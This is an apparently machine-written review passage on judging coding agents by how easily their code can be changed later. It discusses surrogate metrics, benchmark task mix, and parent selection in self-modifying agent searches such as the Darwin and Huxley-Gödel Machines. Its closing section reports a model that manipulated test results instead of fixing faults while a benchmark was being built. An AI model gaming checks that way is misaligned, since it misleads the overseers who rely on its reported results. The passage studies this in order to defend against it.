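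The records of hours worked show that codebases with the same score took 50 hours more under the new instructions, which violates Prentice's last criterion. A company with only the scores would miss this and adopt the new instructions. Checking the correlation between score and hours on its older codebases wouldn't have revealed the problem, since that correlation was strong.

VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the risk of the paradox, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. Applied to code, they are:

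- Could the choice raise costs in some way that doesn't affect the score? In the example, it does so through the reviewers' time.
- Could something else explain why high scores go with low costs? Easy projects may have both, whatever their design.
- Could the choice improve the score on different codebases from those where the score matters? New instructions might raise scores only on small programs, while costs depend on design mainly in large ones.

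If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the score is a safer basis for a decision. Answering them takes judgement about how the choice works, which no statistical test can replace.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies have the many past trials that the medical methods need. An A/B test randomly gives some users a changed version of a product and compares them with the rest, and a large company has records of hundreds. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, use such records to decide which short-term measure should guide the next test. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

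quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance that chance adds to the proxy's measured effect in one experiment, and the spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments. A good proxy has a high r and little noise. The formula equals r times the square root of the proxy's reliability.

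The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose an evaluator can use either a score from long chains, which tracks maintenance costs well but is noisy, or the pass rate on a single extension, which tracks them less well but is more stable:

| Proxy | r | Noise / spread in a small study | Quality in a small study | Quality with ten times as many chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
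| Score from long chains | 0.8 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate on one extension | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

In the small study, the cruder measure is slightly better. The long chains are worth running only if the evaluator has the resources to run enough of them.

Noise also distorts the estimate of r, because past experiments measure both the proxy and the long-term outcome imperfectly, and often on the same people. A group that happens to contain keen users will do well on both. In an artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, the noise has twice their variance, and the noise in the two measures has a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, so a poor proxy looks decent. When the errors in the two measures are independent, the measured correlation is too low and a good proxy looks poor.

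Tripuraneni and colleagues handle this by estimating the noise within each experiment and removing it with a statistical model. They also mention a simpler method, splitting each experiment in two at random and comparing the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. Someone validating a future-modification score could do the same by scoring half of an agent's codebases and recording the maintenance costs of the other half. A codebase that turned out well by chance could then improve only one of the two numbers.

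They tested their method on 307 past experiments from a recommendation system, fitting the proxy on some and judging it on the others. Their combination of three short-term measures had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method of combining them and 0.26 for the best single measure. These are weak correlations, even though each experiment had about a million to a hundred million users. The method also assumes that future experiments resemble past ones, which is doubtful for coding agents that change every few months.

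### Netflix's test of early results

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked whether Netflix could have made its past decisions sooner. They took 200 A/B tests of the algorithms that personalize what users see, covering 1,098 changed versions. For each version, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared the conclusion with the one from the full 63 days. The prediction used only early values of the long-term outcome.

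The two conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time. But about 79 percent of the 63-day results showed no significant difference, so a rule that always predicted "no difference" would have agreed about 79 percent of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, and this overlap accounts for part of the agreement.

Of the versions that the early prediction would have launched, 79 percent were significantly better after 63 days and none were significantly worse. The prediction found 65 percent of all the versions that were significantly better by then. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more short tests to make up for the improvements the prediction missed, but could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks instead of two months. On these assumptions, using an imperfect proxy is better than waiting for the long-term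 results.

Netflix later used past tests to replace a proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how a team took 123 past tests similar to those it expected to run and estimated the total gain from launching products based on the old proxy and on a new one. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it. This is a practical form of the fifth step, since it compares the decisions each measure would have led to, and small errors that don't change a decision matter little.

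Early values of the outcome worked for Netflix but would probably work less well for software maintenance. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, lists cases in which such early values may be a poor guide, including rare one-time events and radical changes to a product. A large share of maintenance hours may come from such events, such as a move to a new database in the third year. The first month's maintenance hours would do little to predict that move, whereas a future-modification score could include a change of this kind among its tasks.

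### Comparing agent scores with maintenance records

It is unclear whether anyone has checked a future-modification score for agents against real maintenance records. Chen and colleagues support EvoScore by comparing models with each other and with the developers' code, but neither comparison shows how much work a project later took to maintain.

A company that builds many small internal services could test the score against actual costs. Each time it needed a new service, it would choose at random between two agents or two sets of instructions, save the first release, and compute the score by making test changes to a copy. It would then log the hours and fees spent on the real service over the next two years. The agents would be out of date by then, but the company would learn how well the score had predicted costs. By Prentice's argument, the result would apply only to similar choices,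 so the company would have to keep collecting records as agents changed.

Public project histories would allow a faster but weaker check. An evaluator could take versions of 100 open-source projects from several years ago, have an agent make the same kinds of changes to each, and compare the scores with how the projects fared afterwards. Public records rarely include hours worked, so the evaluator would need rougher measures of effort, such as how often a change needed a later fix. Since people wrote almost all of that code, a good result would show that the score works for human designs, but it would still need to be tested on agents' designs.

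## Checking whether the later tasks resemble the real future

A future-modification score that predicts maintenance costs at one company may not predict them at another, because their users ask for different changes. The later tasks in a chain are a sample of the changes a program might need, and the sample may be poor even if the evaluator has done everything else right.

### One history among many

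*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that builds an index. The program makes extra versions of each line of text by moving words from the front to the end, so "cats chase mice" also gives "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then lists every version of every line alphabetically. In the first design, each module (a part that someone can write separately) handles one processing step, such as reading or sorting. In the second, each module hides one design decision from the others, so only one module depends on how the program stores its text.

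Parnas then listed five decisions that were likely to change. Changing the input format affects one module in either design. Moving the text out of main memory, or packing its characters differently, affects every module in the first design but only one in the second. Changing how the program stores the rearranged lines, or when it sorts them, affects more than one module in the first design but only one in the second.

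An evaluator who tested only new input formats would find no difference between the designs, while one who tested storage changes would find a large difference. The first design could even do better on requests for more speed, since Parnas warns that the second may run much more slowly if programmers implement it in the usual way.

A public project's history shows only one of the ways the project could have changed, and the changes that were made depend partly on its design. Developers probably take on more of the changes that their code makes easy. If a search tool has a table of languages, contributors will add languages to it, but if the tool is hard-coded for Python, its owners may turn down such requests for years. Tasks taken from the hard-coded tool's history would include few new languages, so they would not show how much harder the hard-coding made it to add one.

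The tests in a project's history also favour code that uses the developers' function names, which may explain some of the missing-name failures in SWE-Maintain. Pan and colleagues used the developers' tests for 192 of their 300 tasks. For the other 108, they wrote tests from the task description without consulting the developers' solution. Comparing the results for the two groups would be an easy way to check this. If agents did worse on their own code only under the developers' tests, those tests would be a likely cause, although the two groups also contain different tasks.

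### Tasks chosen because design matters

Hand-written tasks avoid the developers' interfaces but introduce selection bias. For SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues kept only problems that test design decisions. For example, the problem about changing a database's structure tests how the agent represents undoing a change and orders changes that depend on one another. SlopCodeBench therefore can't show how often bad design matters in ordinary work.

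Suppose an evaluator drafts 100 tasks. In 25 of them, a good early design raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, and in the other 75 it makes no difference. The average effect across all 100 tasks is 3 points. If the evaluator keeps only the 25 tasks where design matters, the benchmark will show an effect of 12 points. A company whose requests resemble the full set of 100 would then expect four times the benefit it will get.

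Wang and colleagues also object that stages written by hand or generated from similar products don't follow how a feature actually grew in a project. Their own benchmark takes its stages from project histories, so it has the limits of a single history instead.

### Reweighting by type of task

If an evaluator reports results separately for each type of task, readers can adjust them to their own work. The quantity to adjust is the effect of the starting code on later success. With p for the share of each type in the reader's work and e for the effect on that type, the formula is:

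expected effect = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

The table gives the CodeThread differences, in percentage points, that Patel and colleagues report for three types of task, followed by the expected effect for two invented teams. A negative number means the model did worse on its own restored code. Team 1's work is 80 percent bug fixes, 10 percent new features and 10 percent refactoring (reorganizing existing code). Team 2's is 20 percent bug fixes, 40 percent new features and 40 percent refactoring.

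| | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 210 | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −4.05 |
| New features | 104 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.8 | −6.25 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 | −8.21 |
| Team 1 | | −7.1 | +0.4 | −6.2 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Team 2 | | −5.5 | +0.1 | −13.2 | −7.7 | −6.6 |

For team 1, the average is 0.8 × (−4.05) + 0.1 × (−6.25) + 0.1 × (−8.21), or −4.7 points. For team 2, it is −6.6. The same formula gives CodeThread's overall average of −5.5 when applied to the benchmark's own mix, which also includes 22 tasks that combine a feature with refactoring.

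The averages combine models with very different results. GLM 4.7 accounts for almost all of the gap between the two teams, and the gap is reversed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A team that uses Claude should therefore apply the formula to Claude's column, though Claude's results for each task type come from few tasks. For example, the 7.1-point drop on refactoring is a net loss of five tasks out of 70.

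The type of task also may not be what causes the differences between the rows. The drop is 4.2 points larger for refactoring than for bug fixes, but the standard error of that gap is about 3 points even if all the pairs are independent. All the refactoring tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, while most of the bug fixes come from other benchmarks. Within SWE-bench Pro alone, the published figures imply average drops of 5.4 points for bug fixes, 6.8 for features and 8.2 for refactoring, so part of the original gap is probably due to differences between the projects. The order of the task types is plausible, but the exact figures for the two teams are only rough guides.

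### Different changes with the same label

The formula also assumes that a team's "new features" resemble the benchmark's. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, tested this kind of assumption on 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks. They measured three properties of each task's reference solution:

- Spread is how widely the change is distributed across files and directories.
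- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines.
- Centrality combines how many other parts of the program are connected to the changed code, how often developers have recently edited those files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three, even when both had the same label. For instance, FeatBench and FeatureBench would be grouped together in a table of results, but FeatBench includes only features that developers added by modifying existing functions. FeatureBench removes working code and asks the agent to restore it, so its solutions are almost all additions, with a novelty near 1. A change that replaces 50 lines with 50 new ones has a novelty of 0.5. A team whose features mostly rework existing code would therefore learn little about them from FeatureBench.

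These differences matter for success. Across six combinations of model and agent software, Shayanfar and colleagues found that failed runs more often involved changes that mixed additions and deletions or affected widely used code. But they measured success on prepared code, so their data doesn't show whether the quality of the starting code matters more for such changes.

They advise a team to compute the same measures on its own completed changes and look for kinds of change that the benchmark lacks. The team should include changes that have no tests or no written request, because quietly dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work. It should also note what information its developers normally provide. If the developers only describe what users need, a benchmark that supplies the names and inputs of new functions leaves out part of the agent's job.

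### What reweighting cannot repair

The formula needs an effect for every type of change, but some types never appear in the data. SWE-Maintain excludes commits that only update outside libraries, as well as refactoring that does not change what the program does. Suppose library updates make up 20 percent of a team's work and the rest has the same mix as team 1's. If u is the unknown effect on updates, the expected effect is 0.8 × (−4.7) + 0.2u, which is about −3.7 points if u is zero and −7.7 if u is −20. Leaving updates out and rescaling the other shares to 100 percent gives −4.7 again. This assumes that the effect on updates equals the average effect on the other changes.

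Reweighting also can't correct for a change in who does the later work. For example, if a company has an agent write a program and people maintain it, reweighting results from agents won't show how well those people would do. Patel and colleagues did not test people on agents' code, because they would have had to recruit a large number of developers. In the coffee-machine experiment, even senior and junior consultants differed in which design suited them. The evaluator would need to measure the effects separately for each kind of worker.

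Finally, the formula assumes each change has the same effect regardless of what came before it. A refactoring in the third month could make every later feature easier to build, so two teams that make the same mix of changes in different orders could get different results.

### Whether to prepare for change

Programmers have long disagreed about whether to design for future changes at all. Chidera (2022), in *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules*, quotes Parnas's advice to start with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change and design each module to hide one of them. This works only if the designer can tell which decisions are likely to change.

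Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argue in *Design Rules* (2000) that modularity is valuable even when nobody knows what will change, because it creates options, which are rights to do something without an obligation to do it. Suppose a program has two parts, and a redesign of either part is equally likely to make the program 10 points better or 10 points worse. If the parts are so entangled that a developer has to keep both redesigns or neither, the developer has a one in four chance of gaining 20 points and otherwise gains nothing, so the expected gain is 5 points. If the parts are separate, the developer can keep only the redesigns that work, and the expected gain is 10 points. This advantage of separation grows as the results become more uncertain.

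The opposing rule, "you aren't gonna need it" (YAGNI), tells programmers not to build anything until a feature needs it. According to a summary in InfoQ (2015), Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, argues that a wrong guess about what will be needed wastes all the work of building it. Even a right guess delays other features that could have earned money sooner, and the extra code makes the program harder to change in the meantime. In Fowler's example, code for pricing piracy insurance could add a couple of weeks to the work of building a feature for selling storm insurance.

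In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck argues that this rule is no weaker now that coding agents can write extra code in seconds. An explanation of the rule in the essay, which Beck had a language model write for future models, attributes the harm to the speculative structure rather than the effort of writing it. Beck holds that building structure too early removes options even if the prediction behind it is right. Baldwin and Clark, who count the options that structure creates, can also be right, because the effect depends on the structure. A clean boundary between two parts leaves many later changes possible, but code built for one expected feature commits the program to that feature.

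Whether a design decision saves time can depend on how often a kind of change occurs. Suppose the search tool's table of languages saves 6 hours whenever someone adds a language but adds 1 hour to every other change. If p is the share of changes that add a language, the average saving per change is 6p − (1 − p), or 7p − 1 hours. Ignoring the time it took to write, the table saves time overall if more than one change in seven adds a language. In SlopCodeBench's code search problem, two of the four later steps add languages, so the table would save an average of 2.5 hours per step. In a project where only 5 percent of changes add a language, it would add an average of about 40 minutes per change.

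Some preparation is worthwhile even for an unlikely change. Fowler allows for additions that are simple now and save a lot of work later, such as keeping error messages in a table to make them easier to translate. Willison (2021), in *PAGNIs* ("probably are gonna need its"), makes an exception for things that take dramatically more work to add later than early, such as the time when a record was created. The original amounts, currencies and dates in the expense tracker are also in this group.

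If every task in a chain uses the flexibility that a careful design provides, the chain will reward agents for preparing too much. To be fair to both sides of the dispute, a chain needs some tasks that the extra structure doesn't help, and the evaluator should report the effort spent on both the first version and later changes.

### How well people predict changes

Software architects have long judged designs by imagining future changes. The Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM) has them write short descriptions of possible changes, called scenarios, and work out which components each one would affect. If unrelated scenarios affect the same component, the architects may have divided the program badly. A later method, Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis (ALMA), requires them to choose a single goal first. If the goal is to predict maintenance costs, ALMA multiplies the cost C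 of each scenario by its probability p:

average cost = (C₁p₁ + C₂p₂ + … + Cₙpₙ) / n

This is close to the reweighting formula, but the costs and probabilities are people's estimates. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, ALMA treats all scenarios as equally likely.

Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet, in *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, checked such predictions against what happened. In 1999 they had analysed a system that Dutch Customs was building to process import declarations, a project of more than 60 person-years. They interviewed people involved with it to find possible changes that would be difficult to make. They later collected all 117 change requests from September 1999 to February 2001 and set aside 61 that concerned programming errors, leaving 56.

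The scenarios covered five of the 56 requests. Nine of the 13 scenarios did not happen during the 18 months, though some might have happened later. The analysis was meant to find difficult changes, so it is fairer to judge it on those. By ALMA's criteria, 11 requests were complex, and the scenarios covered two of them.

The most serious surprise came from a stated requirement that only one staff member at a time would work on a declaration. The whole system was built on this requirement, but large declarations turned out to need several people. Changing this affected almost every component. Nobody had proposed such a scenario, because the interviews were based on the premise that the existing requirements were correct. Lassing and colleagues also note that they had interviewed mostly developers and few users.

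The analysis could underestimate the difficulty of a change even when a scenario had predicted it. One scenario correctly anticipated changes to the steps for handling a declaration, but the analysis concluded that they would affect only the component that controls those steps. In fact, other components depended on the old steps, and the developers had to change the system's structure. An experienced developer on the project later judged 20 of the requests to be complex, but ALMA had classified only nine of them that way.

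This is one system over a short period, so two out of 11 is not a general success rate. But anyone who writes later tasks for a benchmark makes the same kind of forecast, usually knowing less about the users. It seems safer to match how often common changes occur in real histories, and to write tasks by hand mainly for changes that those histories lack. Some of those tasks should contradict a requirement that the agent had good reason to trust, as the customs change did.

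### Practical checks

#### Several futures from one starting point

An evaluator can save the code after the first few tasks and continue it along several chains of later tasks. For the expense tracker, one chain could follow the needs of a household that shares a budget, another those of a freelancer who needs tax reports, and a third those of a traveller who is often offline. The people who write these chains should not see any agent's code, and each should list possible changes alone before the group combines the lists. The tests should check only what a user can observe.

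Suppose the same worker continues from agent A's and agent B's early code in all three futures. It does 8 points better on A's code in the first, 5 points better in the second and 10 points worse in the third. The average advantage of A's code is 1 point, but an evaluator who ran only the first future would report 8. Variation between the futures alone gives that average a standard error of about 5.6 points, and repeating the same three futures would not reduce it. The reversal in the third future is worth reporting separately, because a company that expects its users to be offline should prefer B's code.

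#### Held-out types of task

An evaluator can estimate how far off a score might be for an unsampled type of change by leaving out a sampled type and predicting it from the others. In CodeThread, the average drop over bug fixes and features together is 4.8 points, so this method would predict the same drop for refactoring, but the actual drop was 8.2 points. The method underestimates the refactoring drop by about 8 points for both GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. For GPT-5, it predicts a small drop, but the model solved slightly more refactoring tasks on its own code.

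These errors are as large as most of the effects in CodeThread. Some of the error comes from chance because the refactoring group is small, but an evaluator with no data on a task type faces even more uncertainty.

#### Results by type

A published score should come with the effect for each type of task, its uncertainty interval, the number of tasks, and who did the later work. It should also define each type and give a few examples, because labels like "feature" cover very different changes. A team can then classify its own changes from the past year and weight each type's effect by its share of those changes.

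If the effect has the same sign for every type, no mix of those types can reverse it. In CodeThread, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 did worse on their own code for all three types, so they would do worse on any mix of those types. For GPT-5, the expected effect ranges from −2.9 to +2.9 points depending on the mix.

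## Using later results to choose between self-modifying agents

Some coding agents edit the code around their language model, such as its instructions, its tools and the steps it follows, while the model itself stays fixed. Each edit produces a new version that can also edit itself, so the versions form a family tree. Producing and testing a version costs money, so a search program has to choose which version should produce the next one. A version that scores well now may have weak successors.

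### Choosing parents by their current score

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for agents built on language models, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark results. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that runs and can still edit code. It picks parents for new versions at random, favoring those with higher benchmark scores and fewer existing children. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

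Zhang and colleagues say this rule assumes that an agent with better benchmark results is also better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. There is some evidence for this, since the DGM did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits. But as *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, progress then depends on coding skill and self-modification skill staying aligned. To improve itself, an agent also has to work out what is wrong with its own program, and a benchmark of fixing other people's bugs may not test that well.

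### Clade metaproductivity

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025, call the gap between an agent's current score and its capacity for improvement the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If the search picks its final agent by true performance, the clade metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is:

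CMP(a) = expected performance of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends

This depends on how the search continues, just as a value in reinforcement learning depends on the policy that follows. Wang and colleagues prove that a search that knew every agent's exact CMP could act as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, every self-modification costs the same and proofs cost nothing. The proof doesn't cover estimates of CMP, which are all a real search has. HGM's estimate pools the test results of the agent and its descendants:

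estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

CMP measures how well an agent's best descendant performs, but HGM estimates it with an average of the descendants' test results. HGM tests agents that do well more often, so their results count for more in the average. This moves the average towards the best agent's score, usually without reaching it.

### A small family tree

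Suppose agents P and Q each have two children, and each of the six agents has attempted 20 tasks:

| Family | Parent | First child | Second child | Whole clade | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | 10 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 55% |
| Q | 9 (45%) | 13 (65%) | 16 (80%) | 38 of 60 (63%) | 80% |

P has a higher score than Q, but P's children are worse than P, while Q's children are much better than Q. Since both have the same number of children, a DGM-style search choosing between the two would pick P about 57 percent of the time (0.60/1.05). HGM, using the clade estimates and random draws described below, would pick Q about 82 percent of the time.

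Before either had children, though, HGM would have picked P about 82 percent of the time, because the estimate for an agent without descendants is just its own score. Q's potential shows only because HGM still occasionally picks Q. Both rules would now also favour Q's second child over P and Q, because it has the highest score and no children yet. The two rules therefore differ mainly over agents that already have descendants.

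### The search procedure

HGM starts with one agent and repeats these steps until it has used its budget of tests:

1. It decides whether to create an agent or test an existing one. It creates one if the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the tree has about 55 agents.
2. To create an agent, it draws a random number for every existing agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the clade's successes and failures. The agent with the highest number edits its own code to produce a child.
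3. To test an agent, it makes the same kind of draw from each agent's own results and gives one new task to the agent with the highest number.
4. It adds the result to the counts of that agent and all its ancestors.

This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw even if its average is low. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which makes late choices follow the estimates more closely.

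At the end, HGM makes a cautious estimate of each agent's own success rate, using a low percentile of that rate's distribution, and returns the agent with the highest estimate. At the 1st percentile, the estimate is about 0.69 for an agent that passed 80 of 100 tasks and about 0.53 for one that passed 9 of 10.

The DGM, by contrast, tests every new agent as soon as it is created, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well. Wang and colleagues object that a new agent can fail nine tasks in a row and still be given tests that could have gone to an older, more promising agent.

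### Correlations and computing costs

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best-scoring agent so far. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a set of Polyglot tasks, with 800 tests per search. The correlations compare each rule's estimate for an agent with the score of that agent's best descendant. The weighted correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

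| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench tasks, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Correlation, SWE-bench tasks, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Correlation, Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Correlation, Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |
| Final agent, SWE-bench tasks (initial agent 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| CPU-hours, SWE-bench tasks | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
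| Final agent, Polyglot (initial agent 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

HGM has the highest correlation in every row, but its lead over SICA in the unweighted SWE-bench figures is small. Its final agent solved two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the DGM's. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, so its lead there would also be two tasks. With one reported result per method and no uncertainty intervals, a rerun could easily reverse leads this small. The reductions in computing time are much larger, but they come partly from running tests and edits in parallel, which has little to do with how HGM picks parents.

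An agent's clade includes its best descendant, so using the whole clade's results to predict that descendant's results would be circular. To avoid this, the researchers removed each agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. For Q, that leaves only the first child's 65 percent to predict the second child's 80 percent. For P, it leaves 50 percent to predict 55. The correlation therefore shows whether one branch of a family predicts the best result in another, which is a fair test of whether related agents share potential. An agent with only one child has no other branch, so the formula gives no estimate for it. The families also overlap because one outstanding agent is the best descendant of all its ancestors, so the tree contains fewer independent cases than agents.

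In a search for training algorithms, parents' scores also predicted later results no better than chance. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) compared 50 pairs of parents from the same round, and in 26 pairs the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was better than the other parent's. However, the search had already discarded the weaker candidates, and scores predict less when all the parents are similar.

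### Few descendants and unequal search effort

An 800-test search over 55 agents averages fewer than 15 tests per agent. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed all of their first ten tasks and then did much worse. Easy tasks finish sooner when tests run in parallel, so the earliest results overstate an agent's ability, and this bias faded only after about 50 tests. A barely tested agent can therefore look like the best of its family. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes a simpler search that keeps only the best version so far. One ordinary candidate scored 80 percent by luck, no later candidate could beat it, and progress stopped within four rounds. Averaging 16 runs per candidate mostly prevented this.

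Pooling a whole clade reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't correct for some clades getting more children than others. Suppose two equally good parents have children whose true scores average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one parent has two children and the other has ten, the best child will average about 56 percent for the first parent and 65 percent for the second. HGM gives more children to clades with high estimates, so the best descendants in those clades score higher partly because the clades are larger. This could produce some of the correlation in the table even if the estimates had little predictive value.

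Crediting parents with their children's success can also waste effort. The agent in *Organon* (2026), which adjusts its own search rules, at one point rated each program by the higher of its own score and its best child's. This kept a parent whose own score was 1.13× ahead of a candidate with 2.85× and led to the two worst results in the batch. The agent then cut the weight of descendants' results to 5 percent.

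To compare parents fairly, an evaluator can give each one the same number of children. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beneath the Surface* with 16 agents in four groups of four, using bank customer-service tasks and command-line tasks. Each agent got three children, and every parent and child attempted each test task eight times. In all four groups, the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose children improved on it most.

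This is weaker evidence for a mismatch than it sounds. If scores and improvement were unrelated, the same result would occur in all four groups 32 percent of the time. The measure of improvement also subtracts the parent's own score, which penalizes parents that scored well by luck or had little room to improve. The goal of a search is to find good children, whether or not they are much better than their parent.

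*Beneath the Surface* also tested three existing selection rules based on current results. On the customer-service tasks, they picked the parent with the most improved children 17.5 and 8.8 percent of the time, depending on the agent software, compared with 25 percent for a random choice. On the command-line tasks, they picked it 59.5 and 55.7 percent of the time, so current scores may be a useful guide in one domain but a poor one in another. The same editing procedure produced all the children, so the experiment compared how good the parents were as starting code, not how well they could edit. In HGM and the DGM, a parent provides the starting code and also edits it, so a weak child could result from either poor code or poor editing.

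### The same benchmark throughout

HGM's estimates, its choice of a final agent and the correlations all use the same set of tasks. A family of agents that picks up a trick specific to those tasks will look productive on every measure, and repeated selection tends to favour such tricks.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by running a longer search, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, and then testing the final agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. The final agent scored 8.2 points higher than the initial one on the original tasks (61.4 percent, up from 53.2) and 5.3 points higher on the new ones (40.1 percent, up from 34.8). Most of the improvement carried over, but the new tasks were of the same type as the original ones.

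*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of HGM with a newer model, in which improvements carried over much less to different benchmarks. The agent HGM evolved on Polyglot gained 27.1 points there, but fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro and rose only from 41.7 to 43.3 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual. These percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per benchmark, which would mean the agent solved two fewer tasks on Pro and one more on Multilingual. The very large gain on Polyglot therefore did little for the other two benchmarks, but these results don't show that HGM made the agent worse at other work.

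Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, use separate tasks to inform edits, guide selection and measure the result. They also let the evaluation change during the search by adding an AI code reviewer, which the search replaces whenever it finds a better one. Their final agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. A search with HGM's selection rule and a fixed evaluation stopped improving and reached 75.0 percent.

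Changing the evaluation causes a problem for clade estimates, because the counts still contain the old reviewer's results. The team deletes those results each time it replaces the reviewer. The blog post *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the team kept the old results, and a new reviewer then barely changed the ranking of agents.

### Repeated runs and other ways to improve the search

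*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) provides the repeated runs that the original comparison lacks. The researchers ran HGM's parent selection 12 times in each of four settings and measured the final agents on held-out tasks. The "Parent's score" rule chooses edits using only the parent's current score, while the "Predicted edit" rule also uses features of the proposed edit.

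| Model and benchmark | Initial agent | Parent's score | HGM selection | Predicted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

HGM's selection rule beat selection by the parent's own score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But every rule had the same total number of tests, and the other two used most of theirs to fit a prediction formula. They created only 24 children in the search itself, while HGM created 144 or 176. This advantage could therefore come from trying more children rather than from choosing better parents. Isolating the effect of the clade estimate would require two searches that differ only in whether they choose parents by the clade's results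 or by the parent's own.

HGM lacks information about new agents, which have no results of their own or from descendants. The predicted-edit rule addresses this problem, and it did about as well as HGM or slightly better. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it led by 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.9 to 4.7. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) also predicts the effects of edits and reports better descendants throughout the search. The median run's average success rate on ten preliminary tasks rose from 17.0 to 29.5 percent.

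How an agent edits itself may matter more than which agent does the editing. Liu and colleagues kept HGM's selection rule but gave the editing agent more evidence, such as its attempts at several tasks or another family's attempt at the same task. With the same 200 tests and 24 new agents, the final Polyglot score was 93.2 percent, versus 77.9 percent for ordinary HGM. Removing the comparisons between families lowered the score to 74.6 percent, slightly below ordinary HGM, even though the agent still had extra evidence. This suggests results vary by at least a few points from run to run, about as much as HGM's original lead over the DGM.

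## Guarding the score against gaming

In the rerun of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores rose a lot on the tasks that guided the search but little on two other benchmarks. This can happen without cheating, because a search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it helps on other tasks.

An agent or its maker can also exploit the score deliberately, getting it without doing the work. Cuadron and Gupta found a case of this while building BOBA-Bench. They had a model repair software environments in which the developers' own changes failed the tests, and an automatic check accepted a repair once those changes passed. An audit then found that in some environments the model had manipulated the test results instead of fixing the fault. The team discarded 32 environments and rebuilt the grading system, because the check had run inside the environment that the model could edit.

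Restricting access and reading logs can stop an agent from tampering with test results, but they don't help when a search keeps versions that scored well by luck or are narrowly specialised. That problem calls for fresh tasks or a change in what the score counts.

### Goodhart's law

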